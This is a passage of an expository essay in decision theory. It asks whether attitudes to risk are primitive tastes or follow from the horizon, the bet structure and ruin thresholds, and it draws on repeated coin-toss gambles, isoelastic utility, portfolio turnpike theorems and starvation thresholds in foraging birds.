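# Are preferences primitive, or do they follow from the decision problem?

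## What it means to call a preference primitive

Decision theory studies how people choose, or ought to choose, among options with uncertain results. Most versions of the theory begin with the agent's preferences, which rank the options, and work out what follows from that ranking. On the usual view in economics, caution about risk is part of the ranking and varies from person to person, as tastes do. Another view derives this caution from the problem the person faces, including how often the bet is repeated, whether gains and losses compound, and how close the person is to ruin.

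A fair coin toss raises a person's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The example goes back to *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), by the physicists Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann. Someone who starts with 100 dollars has either 150 or 60 after one toss, an average of 105. Each further toss multiplies whatever the last one left, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round and reaches about 131.5 times the starting sum after a hundred rounds. *On a game of chance in Marc Elsberg's thriller "GREED"* (2021) analyses the game as it appears in the novel, where this figure tempts the players.

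A typical player does much worse. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10% over two rounds, or about 5% a round. A player who tosses a hundred times and gets exactly fifty heads turns 100 dollars into about 52 cents. The player needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, and the chance of that is roughly 14%.

Both calculations are right. After two tosses, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36 dollars. They average 110.25 dollars, which is two rounds of 5% growth, but three of the four leave the player poorer. The gap between the average and the typical result widens with more tosses. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains that this happens because a few enormous winners dominate the average while nearly everyone else ends up with almost nothing.

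Suppose someone accepts a single toss but refuses a hundred tosses in which the money compounds, even though the coin is the same. Perhaps she simply likes one gamble and dislikes the other, and nothing further explains her choice. Or perhaps she has the same goal in both cases, and one toss serves it well while a hundred compounding tosses serve it badly. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) raises the single toss as a separate question after working through the long series. It deserves separate treatment because a single toss leaves no time for wins and losses to offset each other.

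Three terms help describe what differs between her two choices. The *horizon* is the number of decisions, or the amount of time, left before the outcome that matters. The *bet structure* is how a bet's results combine with wealth and with other bets, including how the player sets the stake and what ends play. If she staked a fixed 100 dollars every round, and could always cover it, she would win 50 or lose 40 each time, the results would add, and her wealth would rise by an average of 5 dollars a round. A *policy* is a rule for what to choose in each situation that may arise, such as "toss a hundred times whatever happens" or "toss until wealth falls below 80 dollars, then stop".

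### Preference, utility and the curvature of utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) roughly defines preferring A to B as considering A more desirable or more choice-worthy than B. A utility function expresses such a ranking in numbers. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each utility multiplied by that outcome's probability. An agent who maximises expected utility picks the gamble with the highest sum.

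John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard argument in 1944 for why anyone's choices should fit that formula. Suppose that an agent can compare any two gambles, that her comparisons never run in a circle, that no outcome is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, decides her choice, and that she ignores whatever two gambles have in common when comparing them (the independence axiom). Then there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all gambles exactly as she does. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, much as a temperature scale is.

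In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is indifferent between going to Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 0.75. This number is derived from her attitude to the lottery and represents that attitude. Abram Demski, in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, insists on first finding out what the agent prefers and then finding the function that represents those preferences.

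The theorem does not make utility equal to dollars. According to *Sleeping Kelly* (2025), the coin looks paradoxical mainly because people confuse the bet's payoffs with von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. The average of 105 dollars is a reason to toss only for someone whose utility is linear in money. The opposite confusion is to read utility numbers as amounts of satisfaction. In *Expected utility*, Quiggin (2002) cites the statistician Leonard Savage's warning against confusing this utility with the older notion of utility in situations without risk.

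To compare degrees of caution, economists often use the isoelastic family of utility functions, which Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, write for wealth x as

$$u(x;\eta)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{x^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}, & \eta\neq 1\\[2mm] \ln x, & \eta=1.\end{cases}$$

The risk-aversion coefficient η sets the curvature of the utility function. When wealth doubles, the utility of one more dollar is divided by 2 to the power η, so it stays the same if η is 0, halves if η is 1, and falls to a quarter if η is 2. Negative values describe people who seek risk. Whatever the value of η, someone with a utility function in this family treats a bet on a given percentage of wealth the same way whether rich or poor.

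The formula gives the following amounts for the coin. Each is the certain wealth that an agent starting with 100 dollars finds exactly as good as one toss.

| η | Utility of wealth x | Certain wealth as good as the toss (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (x² − 1)/2 | 114.24 |
| 0 | x − 1 | 105.00 |
| 0.5 | 2(√x − 1) | 99.93 |
| 1 | ln x | 94.87 |
| 2 | 1 − 1/x | 85.71 |

An agent tosses the coin if the last column exceeds 100, which happens when η is below about 0.49. An agent with a square-root utility function (η = 0.5) therefore narrowly declines the toss. Gabriel Cramer proposed this function in 1728, and Peters and Adamou call it the first utility function ever proposed.

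This family does not, however, explain the woman who tosses once and refuses a hundred. Each toss multiplies the expected value of x to the power 1 − η by the same factor, so a hundred tosses raise expected utility exactly when one does. The same holds for the logarithm, where each toss adds a fixed amount instead. An agent from this family with a fixed η, who stakes everything each time and cares only about final wealth, therefore takes both offers or neither. The woman could have a utility function of some other shape, care about something besides the final sum, or have changed her mind between the two offers. Changing her mind would break no axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* points out that the axioms constrain preferences held at one moment, and that people do change their minds.

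### Three senses of "primitive"

Writers who call preferences primitive, or deny it, can mean quite different things.

A preference is *formally* primitive when the mathematics starts from it. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the ranking of gambles is the input and utility is the output. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) notes, a theorist can equally take utility and probability as basic and derive from them what to prefer. Economists once worked in roughly that direction. They treated a preference for one thing over another as a consequence of the greater pleasure it gave, until Vilfredo Pareto and others objected that nobody could measure pleasure. Peters and Adamou start instead with an equation for how wealth changes over time and a rule to pick whichever process will almost certainly leave the agent richer after long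 enough. For the processes they consider, this produces a complete and consistent ranking. Where a proof begins is a matter of convenience, and a derivation of this sort does not by itself explain why people behave as they do.

A preference is *explanatorily* primitive when it explains behaviour and nothing more basic in the theory explains the preference. Whether a preference can explain behaviour depends on what a preference is. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe behaviourism as the view that preferences merely redescribe what people do. If that is right, "she refused the hundred tosses because she is risk-averse" only restates the refusal. Dietrich and List defend the opposing view, mentalism, which holds that preferences are real phenomena, just as electrons are. A mentalist can cite a preference as a cause of behaviour and then ask what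 caused the preference.

Peters and Adamou argue that the way a person's wealth changes predicts her attitude to risk, and that economists have given too much weight to personality. Peters had already claimed in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) to evaluate a gamble by its long-run growth rate "without any assumptions about risk preferences and personal characteristics". That is true of the calculation, since 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 for everybody. But a person will act on a growth rate only if she wants her wealth to grow, and Peters and Adamou themselves describe growth-seeking behaviour as a preference for more wealth over less where the passage of time reduces uncertainty. They have replaced a taste for caution, which varies between people, with a taste for wealth, which nearly everyone shares. That may well be progress, but their explanation still depends on a preference.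 George Stigler and Gary Becker did something similar in 1977, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts. They explained habits, fashions and addictions by changes in prices and incomes, but still assumed stable preferences.

A preference is *normatively* primitive when nobody can fault it from outside. The view that some preferences are primitive in this sense goes back to David Hume, who held that reason alone cannot oppose a passion. Followers of Hume accept that a preference can be criticized if it is inconsistent with the person's other preferences or rests on a false belief about how to get something else. They hold that nobody can fault a preference that is consistent with the rest and held for its own sake. Some philosophers disagree because they think desires are a kind of belief and can be mistaken in the same way. Others disagree because they think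 a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes counts against the desire for them.

Even in ordinary cases, a preference can be primitive in one sense but not in another. A market researcher who models how shoppers choose toothpaste may start from their ranking of brands, which makes the ranking formally primitive in the model. But if a shopper ranks the fluoride brand first because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, that belief and her wish for sound teeth explain the ranking, and anyone who showed that the belief was false would have good grounds to criticise the ranking. Low blood sugar may likewise explain why a hungry person prefers a sandwich to a walk, so that preference is not explanatorily primitive either, but it would be odd to tell him that he is in error.

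In von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, the woman's refusal of a hundred coin tosses is one entry in a ranking of gambles, and the theorist does not ask why she refuses. But she may be refusing because she has worked out what compounding does to a typical path. If she refuses only because she thinks tails is more likely than heads, someone who knows the coin's odds can correct her.

### Outcomes and gambles

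Almost everyone prefers 150 dollars to 100 and 100 to 60. These preferences over final outcomes don't determine whether an agent would choose an even chance of 150 or 60 over a certain 100. That choice depends on the agent's preferences over gambles. Expected utility theory connects the two kinds of preference closely, since the theorist infers the utilities of the outcomes from the agent's choices among gambles.

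Critics object that the method lumps together two reasons for refusing a bet. Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, retell a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson about a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he loves. He declines an even chance of ending up with no copies or three, and a decision analyst calls him risk-averse. The gambler disagrees. He has trained himself to be neutral about risk, and he refused because a second and third copy are worth almost nothing to him, while losing his only copy would matter a great deal. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, gives the reverse case. Two people both insist that every dollar matters equally to them, but one eagerly accepts an even bet to win or lose 100 dollars, while the other refuses because he detests gambling. Expected utility theory can represent a refusal only through the curvature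 of the utility function, so it gives the gambler and the person who detests gambling the same kind of curve even though they refused for different reasons.

Many economists reply that the curve need only represent choices, and that it does not matter what goes on in people's heads. That is a fair defence when the aim is to predict choices within one kind of problem. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that people also use the theory to explain choices and give advice, and that the reasons matter for those purposes. They matter especially when a bet repeats, because diminishing worth depends on the final total, whereas a dislike of gambling may apply to every toss. The standard axioms rule out a dislike of each toss by requiring that two gambles rank equally if they give the same final outcomes the same probabilities, however many steps they take. Stefánsson remarks that people often forget this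 condition. Under it, two tosses of the coin are equivalent to one lottery over 225, 90, 90 and 36 dollars.

A person with no feelings about gambling itself and one fixed attitude to outcomes can still respond differently to the same toss. Suppose a tenant has 100 dollars and needs 60 on Friday for the rent. Every dollar counts equally for her, except that eviction would be as bad as losing a further 100 dollars. She is offered a toss that increases her money by 50 percent if she wins and reduces it by 40 percent if she loses. She accepts a single toss because it leaves her with 150 or 60 dollars, an average of 105, and she can pay the rent either way. She refuses two tosses with no chance to stop, because a one-in-four risk of ending with 36 dollars and being evicted lowers the value of the package from 110.25 to 85.25. If she can stop when she likes, her best policy is to toss once, then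 continue after a win and quit after a loss, which is worth 108.75. An onlooker who saw only her choice about the second toss would think her bold when she holds 150 dollars and timid when she holds 60, although what she wants on Friday is the same in both cases. The difference comes from her derived utility function, which is the value of holding a given sum now in view of the choices still to come.

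Much of the disagreement over whether preferences are primitive comes from confusing these two levels. Peters and Adamou write that expected utility theory would treat a person as irrational, or as reversing her preferences, if she valued the same gamble differently once its mode of repetition changed. That is true if the theory fixes one utility function for wealth immediately after each toss and uses it in every problem, but not if utility attaches to final outcomes, as the tenant's does. She maximises expected utility throughout, and her valuation of a toss still depends on what follows it. Demski errs slightly in the other direction by concluding that anyone who does not want to maximise expected money over repeated bets must not want to in a single bet either. This is correct about her utility function, which has a step at the rent. But on a single toss from 100 dollars she chooses exactly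 as a maximiser of expected money would, and that choice alone does not reveal what she would do with two tosses.

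## Derived utility: one fixed goal, many attitudes to risk

The tenant who needs 60 dollars for the rent can find her best policy by working back from Friday. With one toss left, 150 dollars is worth 157.50 to her, the average of 225 and 90, while 60 dollars is worth only 60, because she should not toss again. The first toss gives her an even chance of having 150 or 60 dollars, so the earlier figure of 108.75 is the average of 157.50 and 60. Economists call this method backward induction.

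In general, let u(x) be the utility of ending with wealth x, and let vₙ(x) be the value of holding x with n decisions left. Then

$$v_0(x)=u(x),\qquad v_n(x)=\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\left[v_{n-1}(X_a)\right],$$

where X_a is the uncertain wealth that follows from choosing option a. The agent looks only one decision ahead at each step, since the function for the next step already allows for the best choices after that. The name "derived utility function" for v goes back to the economist Jan Mossin's *Optimal multiperiod portfolio policies* (1968).

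*Horizon Length and Portfolio Risk* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2002) compares two investors who have the same utility of final wealth, u, but one of them has an extra period left to invest. That investor takes more risk today exactly when her derived utility function, v, is less sharply curved than u. So the horizon can affect her attitude to risk only by changing the shape of v. The only preference in the calculation is u, and the other inputs are the bets available to her and the limits on how much she can stake.

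### The bus fare

In *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, Demski imagines someone who needs five dollars for the bus and cares about nothing else. Her utility is 1 if she has $5 or more and 0 otherwise. A stranger offers her a fair double-or-nothing bet, and she can stake as much of her money as she likes. If she has at least $2.50 but less than $5, the bet gives her an even chance of catching the bus. Her derived utility is therefore 0 below $2.50, 0.5 from $2.50 up to $5, and 1 from $5 on.

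When two such bets are available, the steps are smaller. Someone with $1.25 can stake everything twice and has a 0.25 chance of reaching the fare. Someone with $3.75 can stake $1.25. If she wins, she has the fare, and if she loses, she still has $2.50 and another even chance, so her overall chance is 0.75. Derived utility now rises by 0.25 at each of $1.25, $2.50, $3.75 and $5. Each further bet halves the width and height of the steps. The table gives her best chance of catching the bus.

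| Fair bets left | With $1.50 | With $3 | With $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The limit is a straight line from 0 at $0 to 1 at $5. She cannot do better than this line, because fair bets leave her expected wealth unchanged. If she starts with $3 and reaches $5 with probability p, her expected final wealth is at least 5p dollars, so p cannot exceed 0.6.

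Suppose that a second stranger offers to take her $3 and give her $5 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. She would lose $1 on average. If this is her last chance before the bus leaves, she should still accept, because a 0.4 chance is better than none. If she can make one fair bet afterwards, she should refuse, because keeping her $3 gives her a 0.5 chance. Her goal is the same in both cases, as the tenant's was. With many fair bets ahead, she is almost exactly risk-neutral towards any bet that keeps her between $0 and $5.

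The straight line depends on the bets being fair. The curve would lie above it if the odds favoured her and below it if they were against her. Her attitude to risk follows from the fare, the time left and the odds.

### When the horizon makes no difference

Demski had hoped that something similar happens much more widely, with a long series of bets pulling most cautious people's derived utility towards a logarithm. They would then all bet as if their utility were logarithmic, whatever they wanted the money for. Demski dropped the idea after learning of Mossin's work, which showed that for some utility functions a long series of bets changes nothing.

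The isoelastic family has this property when gains compound and each round's returns are independent of earlier rounds and have the same odds. Let the agent stake a fraction f of her wealth each round, so that the round multiplies her wealth by a random factor R(f). For η other than 1, drop the constant from the utility function, which affects no choice, and write u(x) = x^(1−η)/(1−η). One round before the end,

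$$v_1(x)=\max_f\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(x\,R(f))^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[R(f^*)^{1-\eta}\right]\,u(x),$$

where f* is the best fraction. Current wealth x factors out of the problem, so f* is the same for rich and poor. The expectation on the right is a positive number, so it changes only the unit of utility. She therefore faces the same problem two rounds before the end as she did one round before, and so on back to the start. With logarithmic utility, each round adds a constant, which changes only the zero point.

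Mossin called such utility functions myopic. An agent who has one can treat every decision as her last and lose nothing by it.

Take the same coin as before, but let the agent choose how much of her wealth to stake. One more dollar at stake brings 50 cents after heads and costs 40 cents after tails. At the best stake, the extra utility from the first just balances the lost utility from the second:

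$$0.5\,(1+0.5f)^{-\eta}=0.4\,(1-0.4f)^{-\eta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\left(\frac{1+0.5f}{1-0.4f}\right)^{\eta}=1.25.$$

The solution is f = 0.50 for η = 1/2, 0.25 for η = 1 (which is also the Kelly fraction), and about 0.125 for η = 2. An agent with η below about 0.24 would stake everything. An agent with logarithmic utility (η = 1) and 100 dollars stakes 25 dollars whether she has one toss left or a hundred.

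Samuelson, in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection by Dynamic Stochastic Programming* (1969, reprinted 2011), proved the corresponding theorem for someone who also spends along the way. Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, confirmed it for continuous trading between one safe and one risky asset. In Merton's model, an investor with isoelastic utility keeps the following share of her wealth in the risky asset:

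$$\frac{\alpha-r}{\eta\,\sigma^2},$$

where α is the asset's expected return, r is the safe rate and σ² is the variance of the return. If stocks beat the safe asset by four percentage points a year with a standard deviation of 20%, the share is 100% for η = 1 and 50% for η = 2. Neither age nor wealth appears in the formula. This contradicts the common advice that young people should hold more stocks because they have time to make up their losses.

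The theorem needs more than isoelastic utility, and each of its other assumptions can fail in practice.

Returns must be independent over time. If a good year for stocks tends to precede a bad one, today's return helps predict tomorrow's opportunities, and most investors should adjust their holdings accordingly. *The Myopic Property in Decision Models* extends Mossin's result by proving that only logarithmic utility remains myopic when returns are correlated across periods. It does so because future opportunities add a term to derived utility that today's stake cannot affect. For other values of η, future opportunities multiply the utility of today's wealth, so the investor has to consider the two together.

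The investor must also be free to adjust her stake. Fischer (1983), in *Investing for the Short and the Long Term*, distinguishes the horizon from the holding period, the time between one adjustment and the next. Suppose the agent with logarithmic utility puts part of her money on the coin and must leave it and any winnings there for two tosses. Her best initial stake falls from 25% to about 24%. Her utility hasn't changed, so this drop, though small here, comes from the rules of the bet.

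Finally, her investments must be all she has to live on. A young worker also owns her future pay, and she can absorb a loss by saving more later. In *Optimal portfolio management for individual pension plans*, Gollier (2005) finds that an isoelastic saver who has secure pay and can vary her contributions should take risks as if she already held the present value of all her future earnings. If she has 50,000 dollars saved, future pay worth 450,000, and a value of η that puts half of her wealth in stocks, she wants 250,000 dollars in stocks, which is five times her savings. As she ages, her remaining pay shrinks and so does the amount she wants at risk. Gollier estimates that young savers should take roughly ten times as much risk as they would under a plan that fixes every contribution in advance. Uncertain pay has the opposite effect, because a worker who may lose her job is less able to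 bear other risks.

So the young can have good reason to take more risk, but it depends on their earnings. The evidence on whether they actually do so is mixed. In a large American pension scheme in 2000, 35% of savers under 35 held only stocks, compared with 28% of those over 55, though Gollier cites later work that found no clear decline with age. Among the Italian households that Gollier and Zeckhauser cite, the young held the smallest share of risky assets, and the share peaked at age 61.

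### Risk tolerance as an average

Isoelastic utility is a special case, and Gollier and Zeckhauser worked out how the horizon affects risk-averse investors with other utility functions. They use absolute risk tolerance, T(x) = −u′(x)/u″(x), which is roughly how many dollars someone with wealth x is willing to put at risk. For isoelastic utility, T(x) = x/η.

Suppose that, for each outcome, the investor can buy a claim that pays one dollar if that outcome occurs, and that the safe asset pays no interest. Her risk tolerance before a round of investing is then an average of her tolerances at the wealth levels she may end up with, each weighted by today's price of a dollar in that outcome. When she can choose her stake freely, the coin implies a price of 4/9 of a dollar for a dollar on heads and 5/9 for a dollar on tails. The agent with logarithmic utility and 100 dollars ends up with 112.50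 after heads or 90 after tails. Her tolerance equals her wealth, so the average is 4/9 of 112.50 plus 5/9 of 90, which is 100, the same as her tolerance with no toss to come.

The same weights applied to her final wealth must also give 100, because she cannot spend more than she has. If T is a straight line, its average over the possible outcomes equals its value at current wealth, and the horizon has no effect. If T curves upwards (is convex), the average is higher, and a longer horizon makes her bolder. If T curves downwards (is concave), a longer horizon makes her more cautious. Gollier and Zeckhauser prove that with a positive interest rate, a longer horizon reliably makes investors bolder only if T is convex and is zero at zero wealth. With such a rate, the horizon has no effect only if the utility function is isoelastic.

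The function ln x − 1/x, the sum of the isoelastic functions for η = 1 and η = 2, has a convex T that starts from zero. An investor with this utility has lower relative risk aversion as she gets richer, and she takes more risk the longer her horizon. It is less clear whether such effects matter in practice. When Gollier calibrated the model, departures from a linear T barely changed what young investors should hold, but the freedom to save more after a loss changed it greatly.

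### Turnpikes

Portfolio turnpike theorems describe investors who have different utility functions but follow nearly the same policy while the end of the investment horizon is far off. That policy is the one an investor with isoelastic utility would follow. The name refers to American toll roads, which drivers on long trips tend to take wherever they start and finish, leaving only near the end.

Mossin proved the first such theorem in 1968, for investors whose risk tolerance is linear in wealth. *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* (Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues, 2011) recounts that Hayne Leland extended the theorem and coined the name in 1972, and that Stephen Ross and Nils Hakansson extended it further in 1974.

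In Mossin's case, suppose that an investor has 100 dollars and must end with more than 20, and that her utility from ending with x dollars is ln(x − 20). She does best to put enough in the safe asset to guarantee the 20 dollars and invest the rest as if she had ordinary logarithmic utility. Suppose also that an investor with ordinary logarithmic utility would keep half her money in stocks. The table shows how many dollars the first investor puts in stocks today.

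| Years to the horizon | Safe rate 0% | Safe rate 1% | Safe rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.00 | 40.10 | 40.48 |
| 20 | 40.00 | 41.80 | 46.23 |
| 40 | 40.00 | 43.28 | 48.58 |
| 100 | 40.00 | 46.30 | 49.92 |

At 5% interest, she can cover a distant need for 20 dollars by setting aside very little today, and when the need is a few decades away, she is hard to tell apart from someone with no such need. With no interest, she has to set aside the full 20 dollars at every horizon, and she never gets closer to 50.

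The same reasoning covers many other utility functions. Suppose the safe asset turns one dollar into G dollars by the horizon, and the investor's risk tolerance at any final wealth x differs from x/η by at most B dollars. A certain dollar at the horizon costs 1/G dollars today, so the weights in the average now add up to 1/G, and her tolerance today differs from her current wealth divided by η by at most B/G. As G grows, this bound shrinks to zero, so anything peculiar about her attitude to small sums has less and less effect on her tolerance today.

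Guasoni and colleagues prove convergence under more general conditions. They assume that, as wealth increases without limit, the investor's marginal utility (the utility of one more dollar) becomes proportional to that of an isoelastic function. They also assume that the safe asset grows without limit, that the market offers no riskless profit from nothing, and that no policy gives infinite expected utility. These assumptions are enough for convergence under a set of adjusted probabilities. Convergence under the real probabilities follows if, in addition, returns are independent over time and the isoelastic investor's best policy is myopic. They also prove versions for some markets with changing opportunities.

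The woman at the bus stop falls outside the theorem because more money is worth nothing to her once she has the fare.

The investor's original utility function determines the value of η that she converges to. According to Huberman and Ross (1983), in *Portfolio Turnpike Theorems, Risk Aversion, and Regularly Varying Utility Functions*, an investor's policy converges at long horizons if and only if her relative risk aversion converges as wealth increases, though the "if" direction needs some qualifications. Relative risk aversion is wealth divided by T, which equals η in the isoelastic family. For the blend ln x − 1/x, it falls from nearly 2 at low wealth towards 1 at high wealth, so even a poor investor with this utility acts like a logarithmic one if her horizon is long enough. Guasoni and colleagues conclude that a retirement fund manager who maximises the combined welfare of many savers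 tends, over a long horizon, to invest on behalf of the least cautious among them.

How quickly this happens matters to anyone who wants to use the theorems. In *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models*, Yamamichi (2025) finds that the speed depends on how fast today's price of a dollar at the horizon falls, and on how soon the utility function resembles an isoelastic one as wealth rises. Convergence is typically exponential, but it can still be slow. By Gollier's figures, American bonds returned only about 1% a year after inflation in the twentieth century, and at that rate the cost of securing the 20 dollars takes about 70 years to halve. In *Portfolio turnpikes*, Dybvig, Rogers and Back prove a version of the theorem without assuming independent returns, but they object that convergence often takes too long to be relevant. The table supports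 their objection, since at 1% interest an investor with a whole career ahead of her has covered only about a third of the distance from 40 to 50.

Spending along the way is a further problem, because money spent next year does not have decades to grow, an objection Dybvig and colleagues also make. *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model* (2018) gives a more detailed answer for investors who care about both spending and final wealth. Depending on the shapes of the two utility functions, the policy may converge exponentially fast to an isoelastic one, or to one in which the amount at risk is no longer proportional to wealth.

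*Robust Portfolios and Weak Incentives in Long-Run Investments* (2013) considers an investor who cares only about final wealth, and shows how well she does if she follows the isoelastic policy from the start. As her horizon grows, the certain sum she would find as good as her portfolio gets arbitrarily close, in percentage terms, to the best she could achieve.

### What a longer horizon cannot supply

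The turnpike theorems partly restore the hope that Demski gave up. As the horizon lengthens, many different utility functions approach a common form, but that form is the whole isoelastic family, of which the logarithm is only one member. Fischer asks whether all investors come to hold the same portfolio as their horizons lengthen, and whether they should then maximise the growth rate of their wealth. In general, the answer to both questions is no. With a hundred tosses of the coin ahead, the investor with η = 1 still stakes 25% and the one with η = 2 still stakes 12.5%, and neither the coin nor the number of tosses gives either of them a reason to switch.

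A longer horizon also cannot make a risk-neutral agent cautious. If utility is linear in final wealth and the returns on each bet are proportional to the stake, derived utility is linear too, and the agent stakes everything on every favourable bet, however many remain. Gollier and Zeckhauser prove that a longer horizon never turns a risk-averse investor into a risk-seeking one. It can make her more or less cautious, but only if she was already risk-averse.

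A long horizon also makes the remaining preference harder to observe. Gollier calculates that, at twentieth-century returns, 100 dollars put into American stocks at age 25 would have grown to about 1,500 dollars on average by age 65. So how much risk a young saver should take today depends partly on how she would feel about gains and losses when she is many times richer than she has ever been, and her past choices between small bets may reveal very little about that.

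## Thresholds and survival: when caution comes from position

The tenant's rent and the bus fare matter only on the day they fall due. Other thresholds stop someone from continuing as soon as she reaches them. A broker may sell a trader's holdings once her account falls below an agreed value, and she then gains nothing if prices recover. A rule like this changes how much she should stake, even if her goal and the odds stay the same.

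A player bets on a coin that lands heads with probability 0.55 and pays even money, so she wins or loses whatever she stakes. She wants the highest expected logarithm of final wealth, so she should stake 10% of her wealth, the Kelly fraction. Under an added rule, play stops if her wealth falls to 100 dollars or less, and she keeps only 10 dollars. With 105 dollars and one toss left, she should stake just under 5 dollars, or about 4.8% of her wealth, because losing any more would trigger the rule. With 102 dollars, she should stake just under 2 dollars. With more than about 111 dollars, she can lose 10% and stay above the threshold, so she should stake 10% again.

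### The best stake near a threshold

In *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026) study the same problem over many rounds. Before play begins, the player chooses a fixed fraction of her wealth to stake every round. If her wealth reaches the liquidation level L, play stops and she keeps a residual value S, smaller than L. Otherwise she keeps whatever she has at the end. She still maximizes the expected logarithm of her final wealth.

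Their main theorem concerns the continuous-time version, in which wealth moves smoothly and so meets L exactly. If she can reach L before the horizon, her best stake is strictly below the Kelly fraction, whatever the horizon and whatever the residual value. The proof rests on a formula for how much the threshold costs her, measured in expected log wealth:

$$P\,\ln(L/S)+m\,R.$$

Here P is the probability that she reaches L in time, m is the growth rate of log wealth at her chosen stake, and R is the average playing time she loses by stopping early. Both P and R rise with the stake. Growth peaks at the Kelly fraction, so staking slightly less barely reduces growth but still lowers P and R.

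As the horizon lengthens, the best stake can fall and then rise again. More rounds give the player more chances to hit L, so at first she should stake less. But the loss from liquidation, S, is fixed, while the growth she earns by surviving keeps accumulating. Over a very long horizon S stops affecting the best stake, and she should maximise her growth rate multiplied by her chance of never reaching L. With the 55% coin and L at 100 dollars, the best stake is then about 6.8% for someone who starts with 272 dollars and 8.3% for someone who starts with 739. Staking 6.8% instead of the full Kelly fraction lowers the chance that the player with 272 dollars eventually falls to L from 37% to about 15%.

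Zhang and colleagues also prove when the best stake rises back to its long-run value and when it falls towards it. It rises if L is greater than the geometric mean of S and starting wealth. With L at 100 and S at 10, it rises for everyone who starts with less than 1,000 dollars. In their calculations the rise begins only after a few hundred rounds, which is why shorter simulations seem to show that a longer horizon always means more caution.

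Some of the caution comes from having to fix the stake in advance. With 105 dollars and two tosses, a player who must stake the same fraction both times has to be able to survive two losses in a row, so she can stake only about 2.4%. If she can change her stake after the first toss, she can stake almost 5 dollars on the first, then almost 10 on the second if she wins and next to nothing if she loses. Zhang and colleagues list the fixed stake among the limitations of their model.

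The theorem can also fail when wealth moves in jumps. Suppose S is 90 dollars instead of 10. A player with 105 dollars who stakes 22% and loses would have 81.90 dollars, but under the rules she receives 90. Liquidation protects her from part of the loss. With one toss left, she should stake almost everything, because she cannot end with less than 90. Over 50 rounds, Zhang and colleagues find that the best stake can exceed the Kelly fraction for players close to L when S is 90% of L or more. This can happen only if a single loss could take a player below S. Shareholders who are not liable for their company's debts have a similar incentive to gamble when the company is close to failing.

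None of this makes a player cautious if she was not cautious already. A risk-neutral player with 105 dollars, one toss left and an S of 10 dollars would stake everything, because her expected final wealth would be 0.55 × 210 + 0.45 × 10 = 120 dollars. A player with η = 2 would stake about 5% even if L were far out of reach. Zhang and colleagues use a logarithmic objective, so they assume the 10% baseline and derive how the best stake departs from it.

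### What an onlooker would infer

Suppose an economist watches the player bet and doesn't know about L. He assumes that she has isoelastic utility and works out which η would make her stake the best one. For an even-money bet that she wins with probability p, the answer is

$$\eta_{\text{apparent}}=\frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{p}{1-p}\right)}{\ln\left(\dfrac{1+f}{1-f}\right)},$$

where f is the fraction she stakes. The formula comes from the same condition that gave the best stakes for the earlier coin. At p = 0.55, a stake of 10% gives an η of 1, a stake of 5% gives about 2, and a stake of 2% gives about 5. The player with one toss left would pass through roughly these values as her wealth fell from 112 dollars to 105 and then to 102, with the same logarithmic utility throughout. If the economist saw three people with those sums, he would conclude that they had very different tastes.

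Economists call this an identification problem, because the same behaviour fits more than one explanation. Lybbert, Just and Barrett (2013), in *Estimating risk preferences in the presence of bifurcated wealth dynamics*, raised it earlier for people who adjust their risks around a critical level of assets. Researchers who leave out this threshold attribute too much of these people's behaviour to risk aversion. Lybbert and colleagues demonstrated the bias on simulated data.

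Caution can also be wrongly attributed to a threshold. With one toss left, any stake between zero and 10% is the best one for a logarithmic player who is the right distance from a threshold. A theorist who is free to choose the threshold L can therefore explain a cautious person's stake as easily as one who is free to choose η. The threshold explains her caution only if there is separate evidence that it exists, such as the terms of her loan.

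### Hungry birds

Biologists have tested a threshold that nobody disputes, which is starvation. A small bird in winter must build up enough reserves by dusk to survive the night. Suppose it has two sources of food with the same average yield, one steady and one variable. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, set out the argument that David Stephens gave in 1981 for how it should choose. Let the bird start with reserves x₀, gain g per hour on average for s hours, and need x* at dusk. If its total intake follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

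$$\Pr(\text{survival})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_0+gs-x^{*}}{\sigma}\right),$$

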